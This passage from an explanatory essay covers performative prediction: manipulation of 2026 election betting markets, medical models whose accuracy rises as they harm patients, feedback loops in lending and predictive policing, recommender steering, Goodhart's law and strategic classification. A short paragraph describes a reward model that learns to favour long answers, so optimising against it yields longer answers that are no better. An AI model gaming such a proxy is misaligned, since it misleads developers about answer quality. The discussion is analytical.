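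Voters' dislike of a candidate can cause both a poor result in an accurate poll and the candidate's collapse. A fabricated poll contains no information about voters, so any effect it has must come from people's reactions to it, as in the experiments with teachers and randomly chosen pupils. But McMorrow was not chosen at random, and she may have been losing support anyway. The main evidence that the poll hurt her is her own statement.

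### The odds in the 2026 elections

Prediction markets had some conspicuous failures in 2026. In June they gave the television personality Spencer Pratt about a 75% chance of reaching the second round of the Los Angeles mayoral election, but he finished third, according to Fortune (2026). In late October they gave Flávio Bolsonaro about an 80% chance of beating Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in Brazil, but Lula won. The losing candidate in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor had odds of 95%, according to The Daily Upside.

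Events with a 75% chance should fail to happen a quarter of the time, so a list of famous misses cannot show that the odds were wrong, and testing them requires many races. The Campaign for Accountability, based in Washington, looked at Kalshi's odds on the day before 645 primaries. HR News (2026) reports that in the races the group classed as competitive, underdogs won roughly 30% more often than the odds implied. If that gap were proportionally the same at all odds, underdogs priced at 20% would have won about 26% of the time. This is a single analysis by an advocacy group, and the result depends on which races count as competitive.

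On 3 November the Democrats won both the House and the Senate, as the market odds had indicated. Kalshi claimed that its favourite had won or was leading in 479 of 487 races, according to Head Topics' *Kalshi Prediction Markets Dominate 2026 Election Forecasting Accuracy* (2026), and Polymarket claimed 98.4% accuracy. Such figures are easy to reach when most seats are safe, as Ross Dalke of the University of Wisconsin–Madison noted in UA.News' *Kalshi claims 98% accuracy in US election forecasts*. They also don't measure calibration, since a market that gave every winner a 51% chance would have a perfect record. WGCU's *Prediction markets gambled on political bets for the general election* (2026) reports that three months before the election, Kalshi's markets favoured the eventual losers in four Senate races, three governors' races and 25 House races.

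Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, compared the markets with statistical models, including his own. These were some of the final probabilities of Democratic control:

| Forecaster | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne (Morris's model) | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin (Nate Silver's model) | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% |
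| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% |

Morris ranked the forecasters by Brier score. But when a single event happens, a forecaster who gave it probability p scores (1 − p)², so whoever gave it the highest probability ranks first. He adds that his model beat Kalshi on both chambers on each of the 95 days before the election. Those daily comparisons all concern the same two outcomes, so they are far less evidence than 95 separate tests.

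Scores for individual races are more informative, but the results are mixed. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by a selected group of people, scored forecasts for 16 Senate races in *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Its forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming the Democrat would win the uncalled race in Alaska. McClure (2026), in *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions*, found that Polymarket did better than Silver's model in the House races. Koleman Strumpf, an economist who studies these markets, told Spencer that markets and models "did about the same".

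The comparison is also harder to interpret because traders read the polls and the models. In the Senate race, markets and models differed by an average of 7.3 points from the start of September but by only 2.9 points on election morning, according to Hindustan Times' *US midterms 2026* (2026). Westwood and colleagues describe an earlier case that suggests a model influenced traders directly. On election night in 2018, partial vote counts skewed the live forecast on the website FiveThirtyEight, which gave the Republicans a 60% chance of holding the House. Their odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%. Some traders may have misread the same counts themselves, but the timing suggests that others were copying the model.

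### Why a wrong price does not show influence

The news site *The Lever* cited the analysis of 645 primaries to support the larger claim that betting odds affect which candidates voters, donors and journalists consider electable. The analysis does not support this claim because it measures miscalibration, not influence. If the market's price is the forecast p and the resulting probability is R(p), miscalibration is the gap between p and R(p), while influence is how much R(p) would change if p were different.

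Suppose a candidate has a 30% chance of winning regardless of the market price, and the price is 5%. The price is badly wrong but influences nobody. At the other extreme, voters follow the odds so closely that the candidate's chance always equals the price, or R(p) = p, as with the suggestible depositors earlier. The price is then perfectly calibrated because it determines the candidate's chance. Even a long record of prices and results can't distinguish these possibilities unless something other than the candidate's real prospects has moved the price. The Brennan Center experiment met this condition by assigning odds to invented candidates, but it tested only the effect on beliefs.

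The direction of the error in the primaries also fits the claim poorly. If voters had moved towards the favourites and traders had failed to allow for it, favourites would have won more often than their odds implied, but they won less often. Complacent supporters could explain this, but so could traders who overrated well-known candidates. In Florida's Democratic Senate primary, for example, traders may have paid too much attention to money. Traders on Kalshi gave Angie Nixon a 5% chance against an opponent who outspent her about 16 to 1, and she won by more than ten points.

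Wrong odds can still affect whether people accept a result. After Pratt lost in Los Angeles, right-wing influencers cited his odds as evidence of fraud, according to *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (The Straits Times). *Likely Voters Express Broad Concern About Online Election Prediction Markets* (Partnership for Large Election Jurisdictions, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly four in ten likely voters thought that odds reflected votes already counted or official projections.

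### The cost of moving the odds

If people believe that odds influence voters, some of them will try to change the odds. During the 1999 state election in Berlin, the local headquarters of the Free Democratic Party emailed its members and asked them to buy the party's contracts, because many citizens mistook the prices for poll results. GZERO Media (2026) points out that a wealthy supporter could do the same today and then show the improved odds to donors and journalists.

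Kalshi replies that if a manipulator pushes a price too high, other traders can profit by betting against it, and their bets push it back down. This has worked in large markets. In October 2012, a big order on the betting site Intrade raised Mitt Romney's price from just under 41 cents to nearly 49, but the price quickly fell back. Hall describes a similar pattern in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, during the 2000 election. One trader repeatedly placed oversized orders for a preferred candidate, and other traders reversed each price rise at the manipulator's expense.

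Hall also calculated that it would have cost a little more than $30,000 to briefly raise JD Vance's price in the large 2028 presidential market from 30 to 33 cents on one afternoon in December. People bet about the same amount, almost $32,000 according to WGCU, on the House race in Florida's 19th district during the whole 2026 campaign. A much smaller order can move the price in a market that small, and researchers have found that the effect can last.

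Other traders have little to gain from correcting a manipulated price when few contracts are on offer. Suppose a manipulator raises a price from 50 to 60 cents, and a trader is sure that 50 was right. Betting against the new price earns an average of 10 cents per contract. If only 500 contracts are on offer, the expected profit is $50, and the trader's money may be tied up until election day.

Most election markets are small. In *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group in Washington, reports that 87% of the markets on that year's congressional races had attracted less than $10,000 by 10 August. Its press release, *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms*, gives the same percentage but also counts bigger markets with very few traders. Under either definition, the figure probably overstates the danger to elections, because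 many of these markets concern side questions such as the winning margin. KSL (2026) reports that by the end of September only 16% were about who would win, although those drew most of the money.

Trading is also concentrated, with the top 1% of accounts on Polymarket's international site making 70% of all bets on congressional races by value, according to KSL. A few people can therefore set the odds, possibly without trying to mislead anyone. In 2024 a French trader pushed up Donald Trump's odds with enormous bets. Some observers suspected an influence campaign, but he had commissioned his own polls, and he won more than $80 million.

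Kalshi's reply is therefore convincing for large markets but weak for small ones. Even in a large market, a ten-minute price rise may last long enough for a television channel to show it or a campaign to take a screenshot. Hall suggests that broadcasters ignore small markets and report average prices over time instead of the latest trade.

The reply also depends on the price having no effect on the election. If a higher price won votes, it would raise the candidate's true chance of winning, and traders would push the price only part of the way back. The turnout experiments suggest that voters react too weakly for this to matter in most general elections. It could matter more in a primary with a small market, where donors may be looking for a reason to abandon a candidate.

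## Decisions that create or hide the data a model learns from

Voters can react to an election forecast only if they have heard of it, but a bank's prediction can affect a borrower who never hears of it. The bank's decision also changes the records its next model will learn from.

A high interest rate can cause the default the bank expected. A doctor who acts on a warning can prevent the illness, which makes the warning look mistaken. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

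### Decisions that bring about the predicted outcome

Fybish and Susnjak (2025) use loans as a standard example of a self-fulfilling prediction in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, though they don't measure the size of the effect. Suppose a bank lends to 1,000 people, of whom 100 would default at the ordinary interest rate. The bank's model wrongly predicts 150 defaults. The bank charges more to cover the risk, and the higher payments push another 50 borrowers into default. The records now show 150 defaults, so the bank has no reason to doubt its model.

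Real loan records are harder to interpret. Borrowers who pay high rates default more often, partly because they were riskier to begin with and partly because the rate makes the debt harder to repay. As with betting odds, separating the two effects requires variation in rates that is unrelated to risk, such as small random differences in the rates the bank offers similar applicants.

Hospitals face the same problem with models that predict death. Doctors may respond to a high predicted risk by withdrawing life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. No one can tell from the record whether the patient would have lived with treatment.

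### Medical models that gain accuracy by doing harm

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) worked out when a model can harm patients without looking any less accurate. They measured accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), a common score in medicine. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient who had the outcome higher than a random patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so a model can have a high AUC even if its probabilities are wrong.

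In one hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects, and decides to keep treating those likely to live longest. A model predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped while still treating patients who don't benefit.

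In a hypothetical example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with it and 20% without. When the hospital starts using the model and withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, overall survival falls from 50% to 40%, while the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model ranks patients better because the hospital's decision has widened the gap in survival between the two groups.

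The proofs cover a deliberately simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the mix of patients stays the same. Before the model, the hospital treated everyone or no one. Afterwards it treats only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, so the treatment changes for exactly one of the two groups. Under these conditions, and with some uncertainty about who has the outcome, the AUC cannot fall if the treatment does not lower the probability of the outcome in either group. Radiotherapy meets this condition in the example because it raises survival in one group and leaves it unchanged in the other.

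A rising AUC can still be good news. It means the gap between the groups has widened, because the group with better prospects improved or the other group got worse. Only one group's treatment changed, so which of these happened depends on the earlier policy.

| Whom the hospital treats under the model | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
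| Patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

These results do not depend on the model's accuracy on old data. Testing a model thoroughly on past patients therefore does not assure a hospital that its new treatment policy will help.

Calibration is more informative. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive, so a calibration check would reveal the change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if, in each group, the treatment stayed the same or had no effect on the outcome. Their conclusion that such a model is useless for treatment decisions seems too strong. If the hospital had stopped treating the slow-growing tumours instead,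 survival would not have changed and the model would have stayed calibrated, but those patients would have avoided the side effects.

Researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination (the ability to rank patients, which the AUC measures). Retraining can also remove the warning sign. A model fitted to the new records would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours and be perfectly calibrated, so the hospital would seem to have a stronger reason to withhold treatment.

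To see whether the problem requires extreme assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated many combinations of treatment effects and patient groups. Harmful policies raised the AUC in a number of them, sometimes by more than 0.1, even when the treatment was beneficial on average. They used no patient data, so the simulation does not show how often this happens in hospitals. Doctors already use predictions as in the example. Prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, for instance, are meant to spare patients with poor prospects a treatment that doctors expect to be futile. The paper does not establish whether any of those patients would have benefited from it.

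The table is also hard to apply to a real hospital, where doctors usually treated some patients and not others before they had the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for looking back at a model that a hospital introduced without proper testing. For new models, they prefer a trial that gives the model to a randomly chosen group of caregivers.

### Warnings that erase their own evidence

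A useful warning can make a model look worse. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, and 100 of them show early signs of kidney failure. Without extra care, 40 of those 100 would develop it, along with 45 of the other 900. A model flags the 100, and doctors prevent 35 of the 40 cases. The flagged patients now have a 5% rate of kidney failure, the same as the other patients. On these records the model's AUC is 0.50, no better than guessing, but it would have been 0.70 without the extra care.

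If the hospital retrains the model on the new records, it will learn to treat the early signs as harmless and flag nobody. The 35 cases will then return, and the next round of retraining will bring the warnings back. As in the pandemic example, no single forecast is correct, because the risk for these patients is 40% if doctors get no warning and 5% if they do.

Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated a similar process using 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston, according to *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the hospital system where Vaid works. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care. In one scenario, hospitals used a model that predicted death and then retrained it once. The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive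 models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, so the loss meant more false alarms. A model that has become worse at recognising the sickest patients can stop warning about them, but it can also raise more false alarms, because it must flag more people to catch the same number of deaths.

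One model can also distort the data that another learns from. In another scenario, the hospitals first used a model for kidney injury and then trained a new one to predict death. The new model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower, presumably because preventing kidney injuries also prevents some deaths. When hospitals introduced both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

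Hospitals usually retrain a model because its accuracy has dropped, and these results suggest that retraining can make the problem worse. The exact losses are less certain because they come from a simulation and depend on how often it assumed a warning would lead to effective treatment. If doctors ignored many alerts, the data would change less, but the alerts would also do less good.

A model can therefore lose accuracy after deployment without having failed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could change how to interpret an earlier study of a widely used sepsis model whose performance seemed disappointing. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, added that a model whose performance does not change may simply be reinforcing existing practice. But accuracy can also fall for ordinary reasons. During the first wave of Covid-19,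 changes in patients and care altered the pattern of sepsis alerts, and one hospital switched its alerts off for a time.

To tell these explanations apart, a hospital has to know which patients received different care because of a prediction, and Vaid and colleagues recommend recording this. The hospital could then forecast what would happen without extra care, but it would still need some comparable patients who did not receive it. If doctors give extra care to everyone the model flags, there are no such patients, and the hospital lacks the data it needs to correct the model.

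### Applicants without a repayment record

A bank that uses a model to approve loans will later have repayment data only on the loans it approved, as Fybish and Susnjak point out. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome (the "label") exists only for people selected by an earlier decision. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) mention two similar cases in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Employers see job performance only for the people they hired, and a model of reoffending can learn only from prisoners who were released.

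Selective labels make some mistakes last much longer than others. Suppose a bank lends when the predicted chance of default is below 10%, and the true rate among self-employed applicants is 8%. If the model estimates their risk at 5%, the bank lends to them, sees that 8% default and corrects the estimate. If the model estimates it at 15%, the bank turns them all away and the estimate never changes, however much data the bank collects on other people. The mistakes that last are therefore mostly the ones that exclude people who would have repaid.

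The bank cannot find this kind of mistake by testing the model on its own loans, because the rejected applicants are missing from that data too. It could find the mistake by approving some rejected applicants at random. Among 200 self-employed borrowers, it should see about 16 defaults rather than the 30 the model predicts, which is probably enough to show that the model is wrong. The bank has to accept the losses on these loans, which grow with the number of groups it checks.

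### Patrols and recorded crime

Police records are selective in a different way. The police have some data on every district, but they discover more crimes where they patrol more. If they then send patrols to the districts with the most recorded crime, the records reflect earlier patrol decisions.

Ensign and colleagues studied this loop with an urn model from probability theory. A city has one police officer and two districts, A and B. The urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the city's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol.

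Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate, and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first discovery is equally likely to be in either district. If it is in A, the urn then has two red balls and one black, so the next discovery is in A with probability 2/3. The chance that the first two discoveries are both in A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Both are in B with the same probability, which leaves 1/3 for one in each. After any number of discoveries, every possible split between the districts is equally likely.

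In the long run, A's share of the patrols is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. There is a one-in-five chance that one district permanently gets more than 90% of the patrols, although both have the same amount of crime. If the urn starts with more balls, the final share follows a beta distribution, and it stays close to the starting share when the number of balls is large. An urn that starts with 609 red and 379 black balls will almost always end up between 57% and 66% red. A long history of biased records therefore makes the final share of patrols less random without bringing it closer to the district's true share of crime.

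If the crime rates differ at all, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, where A should get about 48% of the patrols. When half the balls are red, about 48% of new discoveries are in A, so the share of red balls falls. A then gets fewer patrols, which leads to fewer discoveries there, and the share keeps falling towards zero.

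With such similar rates, however, this describes the very distant future. The number of red balls grows roughly as the number of black balls raised to the power of 10/11, so the number of black balls must grow by a factor of 2¹¹, or 2,048, to halve the ratio of red to black. A city that began with 100 records in each district would need to record about 200,000 crimes in B before B got twice as many patrols as A. If B had twice as much crime as A, a fourfold increase in B's records would be enough. Police systems that discard old records reach that point faster, because each new discovery then makes up a larger part of the total.

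Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already simulated such a loop with PredPol, a program then used by police in Los Angeles and other American cities. PredPol uses only the time and place of recorded crimes. It treats crimes rather like earthquakes, as the share price model described earlier treats price changes, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate nearby. Lum and Isaac gave it Oakland's historical crime records and generated new drug crimes from a synthetic population of likely drug users based on public health data. According to Ensign and colleagues' summary of the results, the predictions moved far from the true crime rate, and the program kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods.

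Ensign and colleagues reused the Oakland data to simulate how patrols would be divided between two areas. The records contained 609 incidents in the most heavily recorded area and 7 in the other, which was chosen at random. Yet the first had an estimated 3.69 drug-use incidents per day and the second 2.36. If patrols were split in proportion to estimated drug use, the first area would receive 61% of them. In an urn model that gradually discarded old records, it was receiving all of them within 1,000 simulated days.

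Ensign and colleagues ran the real PredPol algorithm 300 times, each for a simulated year, and retrained it daily on the last 180 days of records. Its predictions were less orderly than the urn model's. They varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct rates. The urn model is therefore more useful for explaining why the predictions go wrong than for describing what a particular program will do.

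### Correcting the patrol records

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data by discarding some of the crimes that officers discover. If an officer had a 90% chance of being sent to a district, the police would delete 90% of the crimes discovered there. Suppose officers spend 900 days in district A and 100 in district B, with a 10% chance of discovering a crime each day in either. They record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Deleting 90% of the records from A and 10% from B leaves 9 in each, which matches the equal crime rates.

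In general, if A gets a share x of the patrols, the chance of adding a record for A is x × (A's crime rate) × (1 − x), and the chance for B is (1 − x) × (B's crime rate) × x. Both chances include the factor x(1 − x), so new records arrive in proportion to the true crime rates. Survey researchers similarly give less weight to people who were more likely to be in the sample. Weighting would probably work better for the police too, since deletion discards 82 of the 100 records in the example.

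With this correction, the simulated urns approached the right shares. The correction only filters the input, so it also works on PredPol without any change to the program. PredPol's predictions then fluctuated around the correct ratio, though they were still noisy.

The correction depends on strong assumptions. Officers must discover crime in proportion to the true rate wherever they go, which fails if they search people more often in districts they consider dangerous. The police must also know how likely each patrol was, and every district must get some patrols, since no weighting can recover data from a place nobody visits. The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, a heavily patrolled district may record less of it, much as a medical warning can lead to treatment that prevents the harm it predicted.

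Reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the police patrol. If reports and discoveries get equal weight and both follow the true rates, the formula in Ensign and colleagues gives the more heavily recorded of the same two Oakland areas about 66% of the patrols in the long run. That is above the correct share of 61%, but much closer to it than sending every patrol there. The loop should therefore be weaker for burglary, which victims often report, than for drug use, which people rarely report. But Ensign and colleagues warn that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and that their correction may fail if reports are skewed.

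Both Oakland studies simulated the patrols, so they cannot establish how strong the loop was in any city that used PredPol. The "true" drug-use rates in them are also estimates. To test for the loop in a real police force, researchers would need either a measure of crime that does not depend on patrols, such as a survey of victims, or patrols sent to some districts at random. Without one of these, a department's records would look much the same whether the program had correctly predicted where crime was higher or had only sent officers to places where they then recorded more of it.

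### Recommender systems

Video platforms both select their data and influence it. They have no click data on videos they never showed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also note that when a platform displays a video prominently because the platform predicts a click, the video is more likely to get one.

The performative risk of a new model can be split into two parts. The first, which measures learning, is the loss the new model would have had on the data produced under the old one. The second, which measures steering, is the change in loss when people's behaviour shifts after deployment. Suppose a viewer who sees an even mix of cookery and football videos chooses cookery 60% of the time. A new model predicts 90% and fills the page with cookery, and the viewer then chooses it 90% of the time. On the old behaviour, the new forecast would have had an average squared error of 0.33, compared with 0.24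 for a forecast of 60%. On the new behaviour, its error is only 0.09. Steering has therefore reduced the loss by 0.24 without the model learning anything useful about what the viewer wanted.

Such a drop does not show that the viewer's tastes have changed, because the clicks look the same whether the viewer has come to prefer cookery or sees little else on the page. An experiment could separate the two explanations by assigning recommendations at random and later offering everyone the same even mix. If the viewers who had been shown mostly cookery went back to choosing it 60% of the time, the platform would have changed what they saw but not their tastes.

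## Measures that fail and people who change their inputs

A borrower with a high interest rate reacts to the payments, whether or not they know that a model set the rate. But an applicant who knows which features the model uses can change them before the bank decides. The application then looks like those of past customers who repaid, though the applicant may be nothing like them.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

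In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once somebody uses it "for control purposes". This remark became known as Goodhart's law, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes it in a discussion of artificial agents. Suppose a central bank notices that prices rise after bank deposits grow quickly, so it caps deposits to keep prices down. Savers then move their money into accounts that the deposit statistics leave out, and the statistics no longer predict prices.

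A later, more famous paraphrase is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is probably too strong, since a measure can get somewhat worse and still be the best one available.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics in the same decade. He argued that the more officials base decisions on a number, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it is meant to monitor. A school that loses funding when exam results fall may spend the whole year on practice papers. The results then become a poorer guide to what pupils know, and pupils may also learn less.

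In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas applied this argument to the statistical models that governments used to compare policies. The relationships in such models partly reflect what people expected under the old policy, so they can change under a new one. Economists call this the Lucas critique. For example, households may have saved most of their past tax rebates because they knew each was a one-off. A government that used this record to forecast spending after a permanent tax cut would guess too low, even though nobody had cheated or heard of the forecast. In the notation of the distribution map, the government has data from D(θ) under the old policy but needs to know D(θ) under a policy it has never tried.

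### Four ways a proxy can fail

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, such as a test score used to measure ability. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

The regressional variant comes from noise. Suppose an employer hires by a test score X = U + N, where U is ability and N is luck on the day. Measure both as distances from their averages, and let them be independent and normally distributed, with variances σ_U² and σ_N². The best estimate of ability from the score is bX for some number b. The leftover error, U − bX, must be uncorrelated with X, since otherwise the score would contain information that the estimate had missed. Its covariance with X is σ_U² − b(σ_U² + σ_N²), and setting this to zero gives b. For normal variables like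 these, zero correlation also means independence, so no more complicated formula can do better:

E[U | X = x] = xσ_U²/(σ_U² + σ_N²).

If ability and luck have equal variances, then when a candidate scores 2 points above the mean, their ability is on average only 1 point above the mean.

An employer who expected 2 will be disappointed but has still hired the right person, because a higher score on the same test always means higher expected ability. The error affects the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a second candidate scores 1.5 on a better test, whose noise variance is a quarter of the variance in ability. The formula gives that candidate an expected ability of 1.2, so the employer should prefer the second candidate despite the lower score. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this variant with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. It calls the variant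 the easiest to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy the proxy is can correct for it.

In the extremal variant, the proxy works over the usual range and fails outside it. Suppose a farm's records show that fields given more fertiliser grow more wheat, but no field has ever received more than 100 kilograms per hectare. A manager who extrapolates from those records and applies 500 kilograms per hectare will kill the crop.

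Noise can also make a proxy useless at the extremes. Suppose 10,000 applicants have scores equal to their ability, with a standard deviation of 1, except that a clerk mistypes ten of the scores as random numbers between 5 and 100. The top ten scores will all be typing errors, belonging to people of average ability. The next ten applicants will be among the ablest, about three standard deviations above the mean. An employer who hires only the top ten does no better than one who hires at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that the strength of this effect depends on how the errors are distributed. The effect is very weak when errors are normally distributed. When they follow a power law (a distribution in which huge values are fairly common) with a thicker tail than the target's, the proxy and the target are negatively correlated among the highest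 values of the proxy.

The causal variant arises when the proxy and the target are correlated but the proxy doesn't cause the target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language model training, where developers use a second model to predict how good an answer is. Informative answers tend to be long, so the second model may learn to reward length. Selecting answers by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

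In the adversarial variant, people manipulate the proxy to get the decision they want. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) recounts an example that Moritz Hardt and colleagues gave in 2016. The number of books in a home predicts how well a child will do at university, so an admissions office might use it. Books are cheap, so parents could respond by filling the attic with books nobody reads.

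Only the adversarial variant requires anyone to respond to the measure. Nobody does so in the examples of the lucky candidate, the wheat and the mistyped applicants. The causal variant requires someone to act on the proxy, but that can be the decision-maker. A government that posted free books to every family to raise exam results would make the same mistake even if no parent tried to game the measure.

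People can respond to a prediction without trying to manipulate a measure. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, use the example of drivers who crowd onto a recommended road to argue that performative prediction is more than a new name for Goodhart's law. The two ideas overlap in the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, but each covers cases that the other does not. So when a model performs worse than expected after deployment, it is worth ruling out noise before concluding that people gamed it.

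### Applicants who can reach the cutoff

Hardt and colleagues modelled the adversarial variant as a game they called strategic classification. As *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) describes it, the decision-maker first publishes a scoring rule f. A person with features x then switches to the features z that maximise f(z) − c(x, z), the benefit of the new score minus the cost of the change. The decision-maker knows these costs and the mix of people in the population, and chooses the rule that makes the fewest mistakes after everybody has responded. These assumptions are strong, but they let the decision-maker calculate the distribution map before deploying anything.

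Consider a bank that wants to lend to people whose credit score, before any manipulation, is at least 600. Approval is worth $100 to every applicant, and raising the score costs $2 a point without making repayment any more likely. Applicants will therefore buy up to 50 points if that gets them approved. If the bank announces a cutoff of 600, everyone from 550 up reaches it. (Someone at exactly 550 only breaks even, and the example assumes that people in this position go ahead.)

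The bank can correct for this by raising the cutoff to 650, which only people who start at 600 or more can reach.

| Score before manipulation | Cutoff of 600 | Cutoff of 650 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 550 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 550 to 599 | Approved after paying up to $100 | Rejected |
| 600 to 649 | Approved at no cost | Approved after paying up to $100 |
| 650 and above | Approved at no cost | Approved at no cost |

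The higher cutoff selects exactly the people the bank wanted, but some qualified applicants must now pay to reach it. If 20 people start at each score, the 1,000 applicants between 600 and 649 spend an average of $51 each, even though they were already qualified. Smitha Milli and colleagues use the term "social burden" for the cost that qualified people must bear to get approved. The bank pays none of this cost, so it will choose 650 if it counts only its own mistakes.

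The correction is exact only because everyone pays the same price per point. An applicant who pays $4 a point can afford only 25 points, so the cutoff of 650 shuts out qualified people who start between 600 and 624. One who pays $1 a point can afford 100 points and can reach the cutoff from 550, so no single cutoff is right for both. If richer people find it easier to raise their scores, the bank selects partly on wealth.

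Differences in cost can also help the bank. Suppose reliable borrowers pay $2 to raise their score by a point and unreliable ones pay $10, perhaps because raising a score takes months of orderly bookkeeping. With a cutoff of 640, reliable borrowers will raise their scores to qualify from as low as 590, but unreliable ones only from 630, so the effort separates the two groups. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, compare this to the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, and note that a rule should then give more weight to the behaviour that people manipulate.

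How hard it is to game a measure may also depend on how many people do it. Hossain and colleagues point out that books would become more expensive if every parent bought an attic full of them, and that a university may audit applications if too many students from one school claim to be top of the class. They prove that applicants' responses still settle into a single predictable pattern under certain conditions, for example that any two applicants burden each other equally. The decision-maker could then plan for that pattern, although real applicants may not affect one another so evenly.

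Real banks must also learn which applicants are qualified, often from features that people have already altered. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, show that any family of rules a program can learn from ordinary data remains learnable in principle when people manipulate their features, as long as each person can choose from at most k altered profiles. If the bank also sees the original features, it needs roughly log k times as much data, or about 7 times as much when k is 1,000. If it must decide on applicants as they arrive and sees only the altered features, its worst-case number of mistakes can grow in proportion to k.

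### Gaming and improvement

The example assumed that the applicant raised their score without changing their chance of repaying. Researchers call this gaming, and call it improvement when the change also makes the person better qualified. Cohen and colleagues contrast cheating in an exam with studying for it. In the loan data that Xie and colleagues use, lower debts and a higher income count as improvements, while opening another line of credit does not.

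This difference reverses the advice to the bank. Suppose the $2 a point pays off real debts, so that a person who goes from 560 to 600 becomes as good a risk as anyone at 600. The original cutoff would then be correct, and raising it to 650 would exclude people who had become good enough risks to lend to. The spending would also be useful in itself. But the application forms would look the same in both cases, so the bank would have to wait for repayments to tell them apart.

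One possible solution is to use only causal features, meaning those that affect the outcome when they change. If a bank weights each feature by its true effect on repayment, an applicant who cuts their debts becomes safer by about as much as the model predicts. The model's predictions can then stay accurate after people respond to them. The rule also gives people a reason to do something worthwhile, whereas a rule based on books in the attic only gives them a reason to buy books.

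The bank gives up some accuracy, however, because non-causal features can contain information about causes that nobody measured. Books at home may reflect how much parents care about education, and an admissions office that ignores the books loses that information. Restricting the features does not prevent lying either, since the bank sees only the income an applicant reports. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper by Björkegren and colleagues, cites a study by Banerjee and colleagues in which a census began to ask about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people understated their ownership by 16%, apparently to look poorer and qualify for aid.

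It is also hard to know which features are causal. High-income borrowers may repay more often because they have more money, or because the habits that helped them earn it also make them pay their bills. Loan records alone can't show which explanation is right, for the same reason they can't show whether high interest rates cause defaults.

A correct list of causes can still mislead people if it is incomplete. Suppose exam practice and wide reading both help students at university, but the admissions office measures only exam practice. Applicants who replace reading with practice papers improve the measured cause but may end up worse prepared. Causal features therefore protect a model best when applicants can't fake them and have no reason to neglect something else that matters.

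Björkegren and colleagues object to sorting features into safe and unsafe ones. Leaving out every feature that people might manipulate means treating the included features as impossible to change and the excluded ones as effortless to change, when most behaviour lies somewhere in between. They propose measuring how hard each feature is to change and giving less weight to those that are easier to change.

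### An experiment with phone users in Kenya

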